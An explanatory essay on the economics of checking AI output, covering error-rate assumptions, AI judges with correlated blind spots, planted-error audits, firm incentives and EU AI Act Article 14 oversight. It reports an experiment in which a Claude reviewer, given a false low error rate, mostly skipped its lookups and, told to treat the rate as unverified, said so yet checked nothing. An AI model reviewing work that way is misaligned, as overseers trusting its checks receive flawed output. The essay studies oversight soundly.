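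The result assumes that she knows the error rate. If she thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, and it errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, she initially saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra mistakes come back. Learning the rate also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%.

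Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. One Claude model wrote short financial briefs, and another checked them against company filings. The reviewer could look up each of nine figures. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed mistake as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%.

The reviewer model checked more when Lijo told it the error rate was higher, but the change was abrupt. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, and it switched from one to the other between stated rates of 2% and 5%. When he told it the rate was 3% and the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40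 reviews, it called the stated figure unverified and then checked nothing.

This is good evidence that a wrong error rate can make a reviewer faster and worse. But the model's instructions stated its costs, and it mostly did the arithmetic. People get tired, miss rare errors even when they look, and rarely know their error rate or costs. They may also check a little of everything out of habit, which the model almost never did.

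Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because AI handled it badly. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with AI and some training in using it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if somebody could undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

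### Does doing get cheaper faster than checking?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* extends the question from one office to the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human experts. In their model, the cost of verification is:

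wage × feedback delay / experience

Feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was good. It can be milliseconds for a program that won't run or years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can foresee some results without waiting. An organisation can safely hand over a task when the machine is cheaper than a person and the organisation can afford to verify the results. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at more tasks whose results organisations can't afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway.

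They also expect expertise to shrink, because machines take over the junior work through which people learn to judge senior work. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't yet show a shortage of capable reviewers.

The most doubtful part of the formula is the role of feedback delay. Taken literally, the formula makes a task whose errors surface after a year 365 times as expensive to verify as one whose errors surface after a day. Catalini and colleagues defend this by treating verification as responsibility for the outcome, which lasts until the errors would surface. That may suit a venture capitalist, but the delay does not determine the cost of a check when direct evidence is available. The invoice clerk, for example, can telephone the supplier today, even if a forgery would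 take four months to come to light.

Skipping review does more damage when the harm from a mistake takes longer to appear. If an agent repeats a mistake ten times a day and the harm takes 90 days to appear, it will have made the mistake 900 times before anyone notices.

Another assumption is that human checking gets cheaper only slowly. The court assistant described earlier cut law students' time per requirement by 26% and made them more accurate, so tools can help, but output may grow much faster than tools reduce checking time. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of output checked. If software can do 20% of the checking, and people have time for half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output then doubles, the share falls to 40%. A 26% saving in human time would raise it only to 47%.

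A fall in the share of output that people check isn't necessarily a bad sign. If the extra output consists of low-stakes drafts, the cost-benefit rule would leave most of it unchecked.

### Can AI cheaply check AI?

The argument is much weaker if machines can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that an AI check is cheap and would get cheaper with more computing power. But they object that the checker shares blind spots with the machine it checks, so the check creates false confidence.

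*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially the more accurate models and those from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so changing supplier may not fix the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cheaper specialised judges repeated the errors of general-purpose models.

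By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. Even that overlap may be more than chance would produce, since two judges that each erred at random on 15% of items would both be wrong on only 8% of the items that either got wrong.

Planting errors in papers tests reviewers more directly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, at about 30 cents a paper, and together they caught 93. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been less than one in 5,000, but they all missed the other seven. For each of those seven errors, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed,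 such as a statement that it reported every measure, instead of inserting something false.

A second AI reviewer can catch many more errors even if the two checks are not independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model caught 56.7% of planted errors, while two reviews by the writing model caught 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from the second model's skill at reviewing than from using a different model.

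The 30 cents also excludes the reader's time. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have pointed to real flaws in the original papers, but he did not measure false alarms. If a person needs two minutes to judge each comment, judging all the comments on the ten papers takes about 17 hours.

So AI can cheaply check much of what AI produces. Another example is the automated check that far outperformed Anthropic's 1,053 testers. Catalini and colleagues' argument holds better for errors that models share, and for work with no known right answer to compare against. Litvak's seven omissions suggest one way for reviewers to use their time, which is to check the work against a list of what it should contain.

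### When the loss falls on someone else

The calculations so far include the whole loss, but a firm counts only the part it pays. In the example with the good filter, an hour of review costs $60 and prevents $2,100 of harm. A firm that would pay for only 2% of that harm saves $42, so it does better not to review at all.

Lijo's formula shows how sharply checking can fall when a firm bears less of the loss from its mistakes. Suppose a machine makes a mistake in 5% of drafts. If the firm bears the full 600-minute loss from each missed mistake, it should spend 8.9 minutes checking each draft, and 0.85% go out wrong. If it bears only a tenth of that loss, q† rises from 0.85% to 10%, which is above the machine's error rate, so the firm stops checking and 5% go out wrong. It may do this even if it knows the true error rate exactly, as a lender may when it can sell its loans.

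Catalini and colleagues add that when a firm checks work, it produces tools and lessons that others can use, but it earns nothing from that use. And if customers can't tell checked work from unchecked, careful firms lose business to cheaper ones. They recommend legal liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay more of the loss. In their model, this raises spending on verification, but they don't measure by how much.

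Within a firm, workers and their employer can also differ over how much checking is worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker's interests separately from the institution's because the worker bears the effort of checking. A clerk with a quota may skip a check that her employer would have paid for.

### Comparing the remedies

Rule-based software has the clearest results, but it works only where somebody can write the rule down. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program that compared research claims with recorded evidence detected all 553 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the unaltered originals. Two AI judges given the same evidence detected 62% and 58% of the faults. An office could use such a program to find duplicate invoices, wrong totals and changed bank details, and leave the clerk to judge whether a new supplier is genuine.

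The Swedish screening trial also provides good support for having people review fewer, riskier items, though its radiologists saw AI marks as well. The benefit depends on how well the filter picks out risky items, as the 60 actions showed, and few offices know how well theirs does this.

Planting errors can give them this information and also measure the reviewer's detection rate. If the clerk catches 12 of 20 planted forgeries, her detection rate is probably between 36% and 81%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 forgeries. To count false alarms, an office should also include some invoices it knows are sound, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does with clean copies of papers. There is less reason to think that planting errors makes people better reviewers, because false alarms came with bursts of frequent targets.

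Asking people to judge before they see the machine's advice has mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who judged first did better mainly when the advice was wrong. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* showed people the AI's answer only when it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they did not perform significantly better than people who received the advice in the usual way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three measures of this type failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

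Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer also takes time on every case, but helps only when the machine is wrong. In the alien-medicine experiment, it reduced the share of the AI's bad answers that people copied under time pressure from 59% to 44%. Suppose it had the same effect on a reviewer whose software errs in 5% of cases, and added 30 seconds to each case. Over 100 cases, she would spend 50 extra minutes and avoid 0.75 errors. That is about 67 minutes per error avoided, which is worth spending to prevent a missed cancer but not a typing mistake.

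Accountability has the weakest evidence for individual reviewers. Catalini and colleagues write about firms, and in the experiment where payment seemed to help people judge AI advice, they also received feedback. Being held responsible, like having a financial stake, would help a clerk little if she could see only the word "matched".

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how much. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks,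 autonomy and context, which leaves room for weighing costs against benefits.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%, but they will catch fewer if both look at the same misleading image.

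The EU has postponed these requirements, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14 for concentrating on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. The evidence on long watches supports this criticism, since urging people to pay attention did not help. The article sets no minimum time per case, workload limit or required detection rate for reviewers.

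Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, cites their delay as one reason for the postponement. By then the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A standard that required organisations to plant errors and report how many their reviewers catch would give regulators a way to tell whether oversight is effective.
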